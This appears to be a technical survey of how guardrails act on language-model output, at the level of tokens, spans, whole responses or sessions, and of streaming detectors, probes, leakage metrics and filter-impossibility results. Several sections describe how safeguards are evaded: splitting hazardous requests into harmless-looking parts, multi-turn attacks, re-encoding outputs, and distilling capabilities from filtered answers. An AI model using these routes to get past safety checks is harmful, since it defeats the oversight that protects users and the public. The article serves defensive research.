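# At what granularity should safety interventions act on model outputs?

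## What can be acted on: tokens, spans, responses, sessions

Safety interventions on language models are automatic actions that change, withhold or stop what a model would otherwise show its user. Some replace only a phone number in an answer, while others end the conversation or restrict the account. An intervention's granularity is the size of the piece it acts on. Anyone who runs a chatbot has to choose a granularity, because finding a harmful sentence in an answer does not determine how much of the answer to remove.

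### How a reply reaches the screen

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the user's request and the text so far. A procedure called decoding uses those probabilities to choose one token and adds it to the text. A request x therefore leads to a response y = (y₁, …, y_T), where T is the number of tokens and the choice of y_t depends on x and on the tokens before y_t. *FreoStream* (2026), a paper on detectors that run during generation, describes all such detectors as handicapped because they have to assess a sentence before the model has finished writing it.

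Many products stream their replies, so the user sees the text while the model is still writing it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models through a service named Bedrock. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) describes a Bedrock set-up in which a safety check runs every 50 characters by default, though customers can change the interval. If the interval is three characters, the first fragment of a reply that starts with "Hello" is "Hel", which is too little text for any detector to assess well. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* also warns developers that partial text may be harder to evaluate than a finished answer.

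### Where the checks sit

Engineers usually call a system of such checks a guardrail. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a common sequence, in which the system checks the user's input first. If the input fails, the system sends the user a preset message and discards any work the model has done. If it passes, the system checks the model's response. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), most deployed guardrails still inspect complete text.

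Other detectors work while the model is writing. Some read only the text generated so far, so they can be used with any model. Probes instead read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. *PGuard* (2026) presents a probe that scores the prompt before generation starts and then scores every token, using the same computation that predicts the next one. An outside company cannot fit a probe without access to the model's internals.

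The account is the broadest unit to monitor. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* described monitoring for patterns of use that suggest a breach of the product terms, separate from the filter on each prompt and answer. A code sample in OpenAI's *Safety best practices* attaches a "safety identifier" to each request, which distinguishes one end user's requests from another's even when both use the same app.

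A guardrail's position affects how much delay it adds as well as what it can catch. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) surveyed guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and tested thirteen configurations. Whenever they ran the same detector in both positions, judging the response added more delay than judging the prompt, because the detector had to wait for the model to finish.

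### Five interventions on one reply

Suppose a guest left an umbrella in a hotel lobby, and the hotel's chat assistant drafts the reply, "We have your umbrella. Call Dana Reyes on 555-0142 before six and she will bring it down." The hotel does not allow the assistant to give out staff phone numbers. Five kinds of intervention could enforce that rule, and each would affect the guest differently.

| Intervention | What the guest gets |
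|---|---|
| Span redaction | "We have your umbrella. Call Dana Reyes on {PHONE} before six and she will bring it down." |
| Regeneration | "We have your umbrella. Ask at the front desk before six and someone will bring it down." |
| Whole-response blocking | "Sorry, this assistant cannot answer that." |
| Session termination | A closing notice, and a chat window that takes no more messages |
| Steering during decoding | "We have your umbrella. Call Dana Reyes through the front desk before six and she will bring it down." |

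Span redaction removes or replaces a run of consecutive tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. Regeneration discards some or all of the draft and has a model write it again. If a different model does the rewriting, this is called fallback. *RAIL Guard* (2026) contrasts plain block-and-retry with a design in which the rewriting model receives the detector's findings, including which standard the draft failed and why. Blocking withholds the whole response or, if part of it has already been sent, the remainder. Termination ends the session, so the user can't make further requests in it.

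Steering during decoding changes the model's choice of tokens as it generates them, so unlike the other methods, it has no finished draft to correct. *SEDATE* (2026) applies this idea to aggressive language. At every step, the system tracks a signal of aggression in the model's activations. When the signal crosses a threshold, the system turns down the neurons involved and pushes the activations towards those typical of non-aggressive text. If the signal stays high for many steps in a row, the system abandons the attempt and returns a fixed refusal. The paper calls this refusal a guaranteed floor, but the guarantee can hold only where the signal detects the aggression.

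### Detecting at one size, acting at another

*SEDATE* examines single steps but may replace a whole reply. Such mismatches are common, so two terms are needed. The unit of detection is the stretch of text a detector reads before it gives a verdict. The unit of action is the stretch of text or use that the intervention then removes, replaces or stops. *FreoStream* makes this distinction in its notation. At each step t, the detector returns a pair (r_t, a_t), where r_t is the judgement on the token, safe or unsafe, and a_t is the action, continue or block. In that paper, an unsafe judgement always stops the generation, but other systems pair judgements with actions differently.

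A filter can detect a single word but act on the whole response. The filter described in AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* looks for exact matches to listed words or phrases of up to three words. A single match blocks the content and replaces it with a preset message. The only other setting reports the match without acting on it, so the filter cannot mask just the word. AWS suggests blocking competitors' names as one use. A hotel that listed a rival would therefore lose an entire answer about local restaurants if the answer mentioned that rival once.

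AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter with the opposite mismatch, which needs surrounding text to detect personally identifiable information (PII) but can act on the PII alone. A string of digits may be a user ID or part of an encryption key depending on the words around it, and AWS advises customers not to submit single words or short phrases. In masking mode, the filter replaces only the digits. Similarly, a detector could read a whole conversation, conclude that the latest reply has added enough detail to make a private person recognisable, and remove only the sentence that did so. The AWS filter also has a blocking mode, in which detecting the same phone number in the same way blocks the entire reply.

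Somebody has to write the policy that turns a verdict into an action. OpenAI leaves much of that policy to its customers. Its interface can return separate moderation results for the input and the output, and according to a reply in *New feature*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the scores are meant to help developers decide whether to show the content. Research systems often build in a scale of responses. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) grades harmful content by severity, revises it at grades one and two, and terminates the process at grade three. *MAS-Guard* (2026), written for groups of cooperating AI agents, can allow a step, send the agent corrective feedback, ask the user for confirmation, or block the step. When several detectors disagree, it applies the most restrictive verdict.

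The choice of action affects results even with the same detector. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared blocking, regeneration with corrective instructions, and steering on small open models, varying how readily the detector triggered them. More frequent blocking consistently reduced the share of attacks that still got a harmful answer. Regeneration worked better on some models than on others, and stronger steering sometimes worsened results before improving them, or the reverse. On requests without an attack, aggressive intervention could sharply increase needless refusals even when there were hardly any harmful answers left to prevent.

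### What to judge an intervention by

A detector's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its false positives are the harmless outputs it flags. Both depend on the unit of detection.

A detector is more likely to miss harm that is spread over more text than it reads at once. One that reads single words will miss harmful instructions written entirely in innocent words, and one that reads single answers will miss a request that someone has spread over a long conversation. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one attack that adapts over several turns succeeded 91 percent of the time against an unprotected Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, and 95 or 96 percent of the time with each of three guardrails that the survey classes as session-level. The slight rise probably means little, since the attack ran afresh each time on only 100 requests, but the guardrails did not help. In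 these tests, "session-level" mostly meant that the detector saw the prompt together with the response, rather than the whole conversation.

Checking small units also tends to raise false alarms. On harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous, a detector that looks for harmful segments within the prompt wrongly flagged 22 percent, the worst result in the survey, though it differs from the other detectors in more than granularity. WildGuard gives a closer comparison because the survey ran the same detector in two ways. It wrongly flagged more than 10 percent of these prompts when it was given only the prompt, and under 5 percent when it was also given the response. These detectors are no longer new, but *SentGuard* (2026) raises a similar objection to small units. It argues for checking sentence by sentence because token-level checks work on fragments of meaning and give unstable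 decisions.

The same detector removes more harmless text if the system blocks whole responses than if it masks single sentences. Suppose a detector checks each sentence and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Masking the flagged sentences removes only that 1 percent. If the system instead blocks any response that contains a flag, and the errors are independent, a harmless answer of 20 sentences has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, of being blocked. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers this figure.

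The intervention as a whole needs four further criteria. One is leakage, which is harmful or private information that still reaches the user, directly or by inference. The redacted umbrella reply withholds Dana Reyes's number but still gives her name, her employer and a time when she is at work. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. One holds back each chunk until a check has finished. The other shows chunks at once and blocks only what follows a detection, so the user may already have read the offending words. AWS does not support masking in the second mode. Information can also leak through content outside the unit of action. For example, the AWS personal-data filter does not act on text that a model passes to a tool, such as an email address it writes into a file.

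Coherence is whether the text still makes sense after an intervention. Blocking a response leaves no incoherent text, but it also leaves the user with nothing useful. Redaction leaves gaps, and a reader can tolerate a missing phone number but perhaps not a missing third step in a recipe. Steering can change what the model would have written without leaving a visible gap.

A workaround is any way a user gets what the intervention was meant to withhold. Narrow actions leave the user more material to work from, and exact word lists are easy to evade by rewording. Broad actions push a determined user to start again, so it matters how much another attempt costs. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* states that the company charges for some requests that its classifiers decline before any output appears, to disrupt large-scale circumvention attempts. It does so only in categories where it measures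 few false positives.

Evaluability is how well the developer, or an outsider, can measure what an intervention does and attribute the result to it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends checking whether a guardrail works as expected by running it in "detect" mode, which records verdicts without changing anything. How well outsiders can evaluate an intervention depends largely on the traces it leaves. A {PHONE} label shows exactly where a filter removed a phone number, while a steered reply has no visible mark to distinguish it from any other reply.

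### Refusals that the model writes and stops that a classifier imposes

When a chatbot declines to help, the model may have written the refusal, or another component may have overruled the model. Only the second case is an intervention, because a refusal the model writes is simply its output. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three types of refusal that a program using the company's models may receive. A classifier that monitors the stream can end the response, and the program then receives "refusal" as the stop reason. A request that fails a validation check, such as one for copyright, returns a 400 error. The model can also refuse in its own words, which arrive as standard text.

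Unlike a written refusal, the imposed stop can fall in the middle of a sentence, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output. It normally comes with a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". According to Anthropic, a developer must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the classifier, or clear the history, because continuing the conversation unchanged leads to further refusals. The stop is therefore partly an action on the session. It is returned with status code 200, which marks a successful request, so a company that monitors only its error rate will not notice it.

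Researchers outside the companies have a harder time telling the types apart. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek's service sometimes refused in prose and sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk", even though the request was correctly formed. The error codes were easy to count, but to find the written refusals, the researchers had to search for lists of typical phrases. This method misses refusals that use other wording. It also can't distinguish a refusal the model wrote from a stock apology that a filter substituted, since the two can be identical.

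## Finding where in the output the harm lies

Before choosing an intervention, a developer has to find the smallest piece of the output whose removal would eliminate the harm. That piece can be a few digits or a whole answer, and some harms do not lie in any single answer.

### A number, a procedure and a pattern

In the hotel assistant's umbrella reply, the harm lies in eight characters, 555-0142. Without them, the guest still learns that the hotel has the umbrella and whom to ask for.

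Suppose a chatbot answers a request for a dangerous procedure with a list of ten steps. Most of the steps are ordinary practice described in textbooks, so a filter that checks one step at a time would pass them, even though the harm comes from having the complete list in order.

In a third case, a user spends forty turns asking about a neighbour: where she works, which train goes there, when her gym closes, when the local school lets out. A friend might ask any of these questions, but together the answers make a record of her movements.

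*Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a paper on privacy in AI systems, calls a harm compositional if each step is lawful in itself, removing any one step would have prevented the harm, and the steps together carry personal information out of the setting where someone shared it, with a real effect on that person. In a cumulative harm, by contrast, every step adds some risk that a reviewer could notice. Because no single step of a compositional harm looks wrong, a filter has to examine the whole chain to detect the harm, though it could then prevent it by blocking just one step.

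The ten-step procedure has this structure if every step is necessary and the reader can't supply a missing one. The conversation about the neighbour doesn't quite have it, because withholding one answer out of forty would hardly protect her.

### What the remaining text gives away

Deleting part of an output works only if the reader can't reconstruct it. If a filter removes step six of a procedure, a knowledgeable reader may be able to work it out from steps five and seven (leakage by inference).

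An output can also reveal the same harmful information in more than one way. Suppose an answer states that a neighbour coaches the under-12 swimmers, that the under-12s train on Tuesdays at seven, and that her car is outside the pool every Tuesday evening. The first two statements together reveal where she is on Tuesdays, and the third reveals it alone. If a filter deletes only the first two, the third still gives her location away, so the filter has to delete the third and at least one of the others. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) gives a general rule for public documents about companies and people, which is to find every set of statements that is enough to support the inference and remove at least one statement from each set. The smallest group of statements whose removal does this is called a minimum hitting set.

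Al Ameen also compared deletion with a milder edit that makes a statement vaguer but keeps it true, for example by giving a role instead of a name. On 188 facts planted in the records of invented companies, both edits hid every fact from four language models, and the vaguer wording changed 40 percent fewer characters. This was an easy test, because each fact appeared in only one place. Even so, an unedited sentence nearby let the models approximate one of the hidden facts.

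Another advantage of vaguer wording is that it leaves no conspicuous gap. Al Ameen describes how investors estimated a retailer's sales from its sequential order numbers. The retailer began skipping numbers, but timed counts exposed the skipping. Removing names from records has a similar weakness. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) points out that a zip code, gender and date of birth may still identify one person.

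Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure such leakage. They distinguish two kinds of adversary. A security adversary succeeds only if the model produces a forbidden text, which is what most tests of filters check. An inferential adversary succeeds by becoming more confident of a forbidden answer, whatever the model wrote. Let p₀ be the probability that this adversary gives to the correct answer before seeing the model's output, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is then

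IIL = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures how much the adversary's confidence has grown, and the factor p₁ gives more weight to growth that ends in near-certainty. Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the leakage is about 2 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

The same formula can score a redacted answer. Suppose the umbrella reply also gives the front desk's number, 555-0100, and the guest knows that all staff numbers begin with 555-01. Redacting Dana Reyes's number then leaves 100 candidates instead of ten million. The leakage is 0.01 × ln(100,000), or about 0.12, compared with 16 for the full number. But a determined caller could try all hundred numbers, so the measure understates the leakage of anything that a reader can easily check by trial.

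Sometimes the output contains no harmful span to remove. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a secret number. All eight refused to reveal it, but a trained decoder recovered up to 82 percent of four-digit secrets from statistical traces in the leakiest model's answers to harmless requests. More emphatic secrecy instructions increased that model's leakage. Two of the eight had no measurable leakage for secrets of four digits or more.

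### Whether a filter can ever be certain

Whether a text is harmful also depends on what the reader knows, because some readers can decode text that looks innocent to everyone else. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) built a formal argument on this in *LLM Censorship*. They define censorship as a function that leaves a text unchanged if it belongs to a set P of permissible texts, and otherwise replaces it with a permissible one, such as an apology. The rule for belonging to P can be syntactic, based on the text's characters, as with a list of banned words, or semantic, based on its meaning, as with a ban on instructions for crimes.

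Their main theorem concerns semantic rules for outputs. It assumes that if a text is impermissible, so is any re-encoding of it that the recipient can reverse, and that the model can apply whatever re-encoding the user describes. If the filter doesn't know which re-encodings the user can reverse, it follows that either every possible text is permissible or none is.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose P contains some texts and excludes others. Then some re-encoding turns excluded texts into permissible ones, so an output that looks permissible could be a re-encoded excluded text. Since the user may be able to reverse the re-encoding, the first premise makes that output impermissible.

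The argument treats every output that might hide harmful text as harmful. It rules out a filter that is never wrong, but doesn't estimate how often a real filter would be wrong. The authors also acknowledge that the second premise may fail for existing models, though tools such as code interpreters make it easier to satisfy. The theorem covers only filters that judge the output alone, not classifiers that read the whole exchange. In *Position*, a revised version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concede that insisting on guaranteed verification may be overly conservative.

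The 2023 paper makes a separate argument about code. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is malicious. The theorem strictly holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory, but virus detection shows how hard the problem is in practice.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) later proved a result for filters that see both the prompt and the answer. For any model, there exist a second model of similar speed and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. This is again a worst-case result, and they admit that the models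 in their companion results on prompt filters behave in contrived ways. They also note that output filters are trivial to build wherever harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not apply to a phone number. Their example of a hard case is a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

### Harmless answers that add up

A user can also obtain harmful content without disguising it, by assembling it from permissible parts. In the 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues write an impermissible text as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are permissible pieces and S is the structure that joins them. If the user obtains each piece in a separate conversation, a filter that checks one conversation at a time has access to neither the other pieces nor S. This defeats both syntactic and semantic rules. However, the user must already know S and what to ask for. For example, a model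 that supplies individual letters doesn't help a user produce a harmful text, because the user would need to know the text already to arrange them.

Publishers of statistics have a similar problem. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) describes two sets of data products that each pass as low risk but together cause a catastrophic privacy violation. A method of assessing risk "composes well" if reviewing each set separately gives a predictable upper limit on their combined risk.

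In the 2024 leakage paper, Glukhov and colleagues derive such a limit for model answers. If a safety mechanism keeps the worst-case expected leakage from each answer to at most ε, the leakage from k answers is at most kε plus a term for dependence between the answers. That term disappears under certain independence conditions. Under those conditions, to guarantee a total of at most 1 over 50 answers, a developer would have to hold each answer to 0.02.

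In the paper's example, a mechanism meets the limit by returning the model's answer with probability t and an empty answer otherwise, where t is ε divided by the worst-case leakage of an unfiltered answer. If ε is 0.02 and the worst case is 0.5, users get 4 percent of their answers. The paper also proves that, under any mechanism that meets the limit, an honest user can learn less the closer their question is to a forbidden one. These guarantees are demanding partly because the mechanism keeps no information between conversations. They also depend on a worst case over all questions and all adversaries, which the developer of a general chatbot has no obvious way to compute.

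Experiments suggest that accumulation is also a practical problem. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) used fifty hazardous biology questions that a weak model could not answer. GPT-5 answered about 1 percent of them when asked directly. The weak model then split the questions into harmless-looking parts, and GPT-5 answered 48 percent of those. With these answers, the weak model got about half of the original questions right. A guard model that read each part separately did little better than chance at telling parts of hazardous questions from parts of permitted ones. Judging a user's most suspicious requests together improved detection, though false positives rose again when harmful requests were rare in the user's history.

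A harmful task can be split into parts that almost all look harmless. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 harmful agent tasks into subtasks and showed each subtask alone to three guard models, which judged about 97 percent of them benign. The parts of a harmful disclosure can also come from different systems. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studied groups of AI agents that each hold part of a private fact. Leakage fell when each agent reasoned about what an adversary might want, but the agents became noticeably less useful. Letting them consult one another before answering gave a better balance between privacy and usefulness.

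In one extreme case, the harm appears only after a model's answers have left the system. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training open models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40 percent of the gap in hazardous chemistry between those models and an unrestricted frontier model. A filter on single outputs could not have found the harm because each output was harmless.

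A detector may recognise that a sequence is harmful without finding where the harm begins. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on agent tasks that a user had split into innocuous requests. Several monitors flagged more than 90 percent of the harmful runs, but even the monitor with the best timing raised its first flag after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the harm was complete in only half of them. Most mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. The starting point is also hard to define. When different AI models labelled it in the same 40 runs, they agreed on the exact message in 67.5 percent of cases.

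### What each mistake costs

Where the harm lies limits the choice of granularity, and the cost of mistakes helps to settle it. A simple model adds the harm that gets through to the value that false positives destroy:

cost = M × h + F × v

Here M is the number of harmful outputs that the intervention misses, h is the harm each one does, F is the number of false positives, and v is the value lost to each one. For a given detector, F is the same whatever the system does to the flagged text, but v depends heavily on how much text the system acts on at once.

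Suppose 20 of 10,000 answers contain a private phone number and a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags about 100 harmless answers, so at least five in six of its flags are wrong. Redaction removes a few words from each of those harmless answers. If this removes a twentieth of an answer's value, the total loss equals five answers. Blocking loses all 100, plus the useful parts of the answers that did contain a number.

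The balance changes if the 20 answers contain the dangerous procedure instead. If the detector catches 18 of them and redaction removes one step from each, but half of the readers can supply the missing step, then redaction in effect lets through nine more procedures than blocking does. Blocking still loses the equivalent of 95 more ordinary answers to false positives. It is therefore the better choice if one leaked procedure does more harm than the loss of about eleven ordinary answers (95/9), as a dangerous procedure surely does.

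When the detector judges a whole conversation, as in the example about the neighbour, a false positive ends somebody's session early. If the 10,000 answers belong to 1,000 conversations and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, it ends about ten. If it stops them halfway through on average, users lose about 50 answers. That is fewer than under blocking, because the detector classifies a tenth as many items, but only ten people lose them all, and some of those people may have been in the middle of long tasks.

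Because misuse is rare, Pramod and colleagues compare monitors by how much harm each catches while flagging at most 10 percent of harmless traffic. That limit would allow about 1,000 false positives in the 10,000 answers, or fifty for every answer that contained a phone number.

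## Deciding how much text to check before the user sees it

A detector that runs while the model is writing can stop a reply part-way, but it has less context than one that reads the finished answer. If the detector only checks finished answers, the user either waits for the whole reply or reads it before it has been checked. The developer therefore has to decide how often to check and how much unchecked text to hold back.

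### Delay, exposure and false stops

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token answer in 25-token sentences, at 50 tokens a second. The product shows each piece of text once it passes its check, and the checks take no time.

| Piece checked | Checks per answer | Wait before any text appears | False-alarm rate per check that stops 1 percent of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1,000 | 0.02 seconds | 1 in 100,000 |
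| Sentence | 40 | 0.5 seconds | 1 in 4,000 |
| Finished answer | 1 | 20 seconds | 1 in 100 |

The last column assumes that a single flag stops the reply and that errors are independent. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per token, the chance of wrongly stopping a harmless 1,000-token answer is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 percent. To match the false-positive rate of a detector that reads the finished answer, a token-level detector must therefore be a thousand times as reliable per check, although it nearly always has less text to go on.

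Real errors cluster, so the true share of wrongful stops would be lower, but most of them would affect people who ask about medicine, security or crime for good reasons, such as preventing an overdose.

Exposure depends on how late the detector fires. If it fires d tokens after the harm begins, and the product keeps the latest b tokens in a hold-back buffer, then

harmful tokens shown = max(0, d − b)

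and the text reaches the user b/v seconds late, where v is the writing speed in tokens per second. A detector that fires 40 tokens late exposes 40 harmful tokens if there is no buffer. A 40-token buffer reduces that to none and costs 0.8 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The user waits only once, at the start of the reply, but every user waits, including the great majority whose answers are harmless.

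Forty tokens is roughly thirty English words, which is more than enough to reveal Dana Reyes's phone number but would probably cover only a step or two of the dangerous ten-step procedure. So a lag that is tolerable for one harm can be a complete failure for another. The lag also varies from answer to answer, so a developer who sizes the buffer to the average lag will still expose harmful text whenever the detector is slower than average.

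### Learning to judge unfinished text

The simplest way to build a streaming detector is to take one that classifies finished answers and run it on every partial answer. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on finished answers. The model wrongly flagged about 7 percent of harmless answers when it checked them after they were finished, but wrongly stopped about 37 percent when it checked them token by token.

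The Streaming Content Monitor is a detector trained on unfinished text. This training requires a label for each token, so its developers built FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompts with answers. A language model first marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. Within the harmful sentences, the developers labelled content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, and function words such as prepositions as harmless. They had tried two subtler methods, including asking a strong model to pick out the harmful words, but found that neither gave reasonable labels. About a third of the words in FineHarm's harmful answers are labelled harmful.

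During training, the monitor scores both single tokens and the whole answer. It is penalized when the two scores disagree, for example when it rates an answer as harmful but none of the tokens in it. This pushes the token scores to reflect whether the answer will turn out to be harmful. In use, only the token scorer runs, and the system stops the reply after k harmful tokens.

On FineHarm's test set, the monitor reached a macro F1 between 95.6 and 97.9 out of 100, depending on its size, which is comparable to detectors that read the finished answer. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. The monitor stopped harmful answers after 18 percent of their tokens on average, and about half of them within the first 10 percent.

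Raising k, the number of harmful tokens the monitor must detect before it stops a response, reduces false stops but misses more harmful responses. As k increased, the monitor's precision rose from about 84 to 98 percent, while its sensitivity fell from about 99 to 91 percent. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for children's products and a larger one for customer service, where false stops annoy people more.

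The 18 percent figure is measured from the start of the answer rather than the start of the harm, so it doesn't give the lag d, which a developer needs to size a buffer. It also doesn't show what triggered the monitor. The monitor reads the prompt as well as the answer, and 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers in FineHarm respond to harmful prompts. A detector could stop many of them early by recognising a harmful prompt.

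Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) found in *HaloGuard 2.0* that their own detector relied on the prompt rather than the answer. They tested it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, so that the prompt could not help. It judged only 13.9 percent of the pairs correctly. The cause was the training data, where 97.8 percent of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the detector could do well in training without reading past the prompt.

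To correct this, they trained the detector further on 106,043 new answers designed around the detector's errors. In about half of the unsafe answers, the harm starts partway through, at a point they set when generating the text. They then averaged the weights of the old and new detectors. Average F1 on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38 percent. The result suggests that developers who buy or build a streaming detector should test it on matched pairs, because a detector that relies on the shortcut may still score well on an ordinary benchmark.

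Many streaming detectors stop a reply only after two unsafe tokens in a row, which filters out isolated errors. Lenin and colleagues use a threshold of 0.70 for two consecutive tokens, but also stop the reply if a single token reaches 0.975. They wanted to catch harmful answers of one to three tokens, which a rule that waits for a long run of high scores can't do. Missing these answers hardly affects such a rule's benchmark results because they are rare in the tests.

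### Reading the model's own activations

The Streaming Content Monitor and HaloGuard are separate models that need their own memory and computing time. A probe avoids most of this overhead by reusing the generating model's activations. *PGuard* reduced its host system's maximum tokens per second by at most 2.3 percent on a 122-billion-parameter model. The abstract of *Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026) reports that a probe on a single middle layer reproduced most of a strong guard model's decisions, taking under a millisecond per token, though it describes the probe as optimised for speed rather than accuracy.

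Kelp, a probe with 20 million parameters, is also trained without token labels. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) had labels only for whole answers, so they assumed that the last ten tokens share the answer's label and that the first ten are harmless. Training also penalizes the probe if its harm score falls after rising, because harmful text doesn't become harmless as the model continues writing. The probe carries a small memory from token to token, so weak signs of harm can accumulate.

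Earlier probes had mostly learned from text that other models wrote. For Kelp, the team had ten open models produce their own answers, and labelled 268,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They then scored detectors by the verdict on the last token, and again by a stricter rule that stops the reply if any token is flagged as harmful. On one text benchmark, the F1 of an earlier probe, ShieldHead, fell from 58.5 to 33.1 under the stricter rule, while Kelp's fell only from 84.6 to 83.3. The comparison shows that errors on single tokens can add up quickly when training doesn't discourage them.

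Kelp took 0.42 milliseconds per token and reduced the share of harmful answers from 16.5 to 2.0 percent. The model's score on a general helpfulness test fell from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. But in that experiment a standard refusal replaced each flagged answer entirely, so the 2.0 percent leaves out any text a user would have read before the flag. A product that doesn't buffer its output would do worse.

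### Harm on the page and harm to come

A reply that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working recipe. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should wait until a recipe appears or estimate beforehand how likely one is.

Detectors that wait look for the point where the text becomes unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* places Qwen3Guard-Stream, one of Alibaba's open safety models, in this group. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also describes a version that reads finished answers. Both versions can label text "controversial", a category between safe and unsafe that a customer can treat strictly or loosely. On six benchmarks, the strict streaming version with 8 billion parameters averaged an F1 of 80.4, about three points below the 83.6 of its counterpart that reads the finished answer.

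StreamGuard, the detector that *Predict, Don't React* introduces, forecasts instead. Its target for a partial answer is the average harmfulness of the ways the answer might continue:

V(x, y₁…y_t) = E[harm(x, y₁…y_t + continuation)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁…y_t is the text so far, and harm is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for the completed answer. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the developers had four models each write four continuations of a partial answer, scored all sixteen with a Qwen3Guard model, and took the mean. If twelve of the sixteen scored 1 and the rest 0, the training target would be 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this mean from the partial answer alone, so it doesn't need to generate continuations when in use.

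StreamGuard's 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 81.9 on the same six benchmarks. On 813 unsafe answers with a marked first unsafe sentence, it stopped 92.6 percent by the end of that sentence and 2.5 percent later, and never stopped 4.9 percent. The strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size stopped 89.9 percent by the end of the sentence and 2.2 percent later, and never stopped 7.9 percent. The two had almost the same false positive rate on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, 4.5 and 4.6 percent. But a smaller StreamGuard had a rate of 6.0 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for a slightly larger Qwen3Guard-Stream.

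The developers could also make StreamGuard more or less cautious by changing how they combined the sixteen scores. Training on the worst continuation instead of the average raised timely stops to 95.1 percent and false positives to 6.8 percent. Training on the best continuation lowered these rates to 82.5 and 4.1 percent. So the amount of harm a forecaster prevents depends partly on the weight its developers give to unlikely continuations.

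The two approaches are closer than this contrast suggests, because both give a detector some information about text that hasn't been generated yet. According to Lenin and colleagues, Qwen3Guard's developers also sampled continuations to find where an answer turns unsafe. They looked for the earliest point from which most continuations were unsafe, and had a language model confirm it. Similarly, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, another streaming system, are trained to predict the finished answer's label from each partial answer.

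In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark the first explicitly harmful token in each of 300 answers. The detectors Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor flagged harm near the start of an answer much more often than people marked it there. Fang and colleagues consider these stops premature and think they result from training on token labels, which makes detectors react to isolated keywords.

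*Predict, Don't React* would count the same stops as successes, because its test treats any stop before the end of the first unsafe sentence as timely, however early. In 91 percent of its examples, that sentence is the first in the answer, which leaves little room to stop too early. The human-marked test has the opposite bias. Fang and colleagues chose answers whose harmful part was easy to locate, which suits a detector of explicit harm better than a forecaster.

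NExT-Guard scores each token without needing token labels. It starts from a guard model that reads finished answers and uses a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. The developers compare safe and unsafe examples, typically keep the 32 features that best distinguish them, and add up those features' activity at each token. The points where NExT-Guard stopped answers closely followed the points where humans had marked the start of unsafe text. Its average F1 on three sets of answers was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best rival streaming method.

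*PGuard* retested NExT-Guard and got a much less favourable result. NExT-Guard wrongly stopped 44 percent of answers to harmless prompts that sound risky, compared with 6.2 percent for the Streaming Content Monitor, 0.45 percent for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and between 4.2 and 7.1 percent for PGuard's own versions. PGuard's developers, who work for Alibaba, had to calibrate NExT-Guard themselves because no official settings were available, so the 44 percent may partly reflect a poor threshold. On ordinary requests and conversations, NExT-Guard's rate was 4.3 percent.

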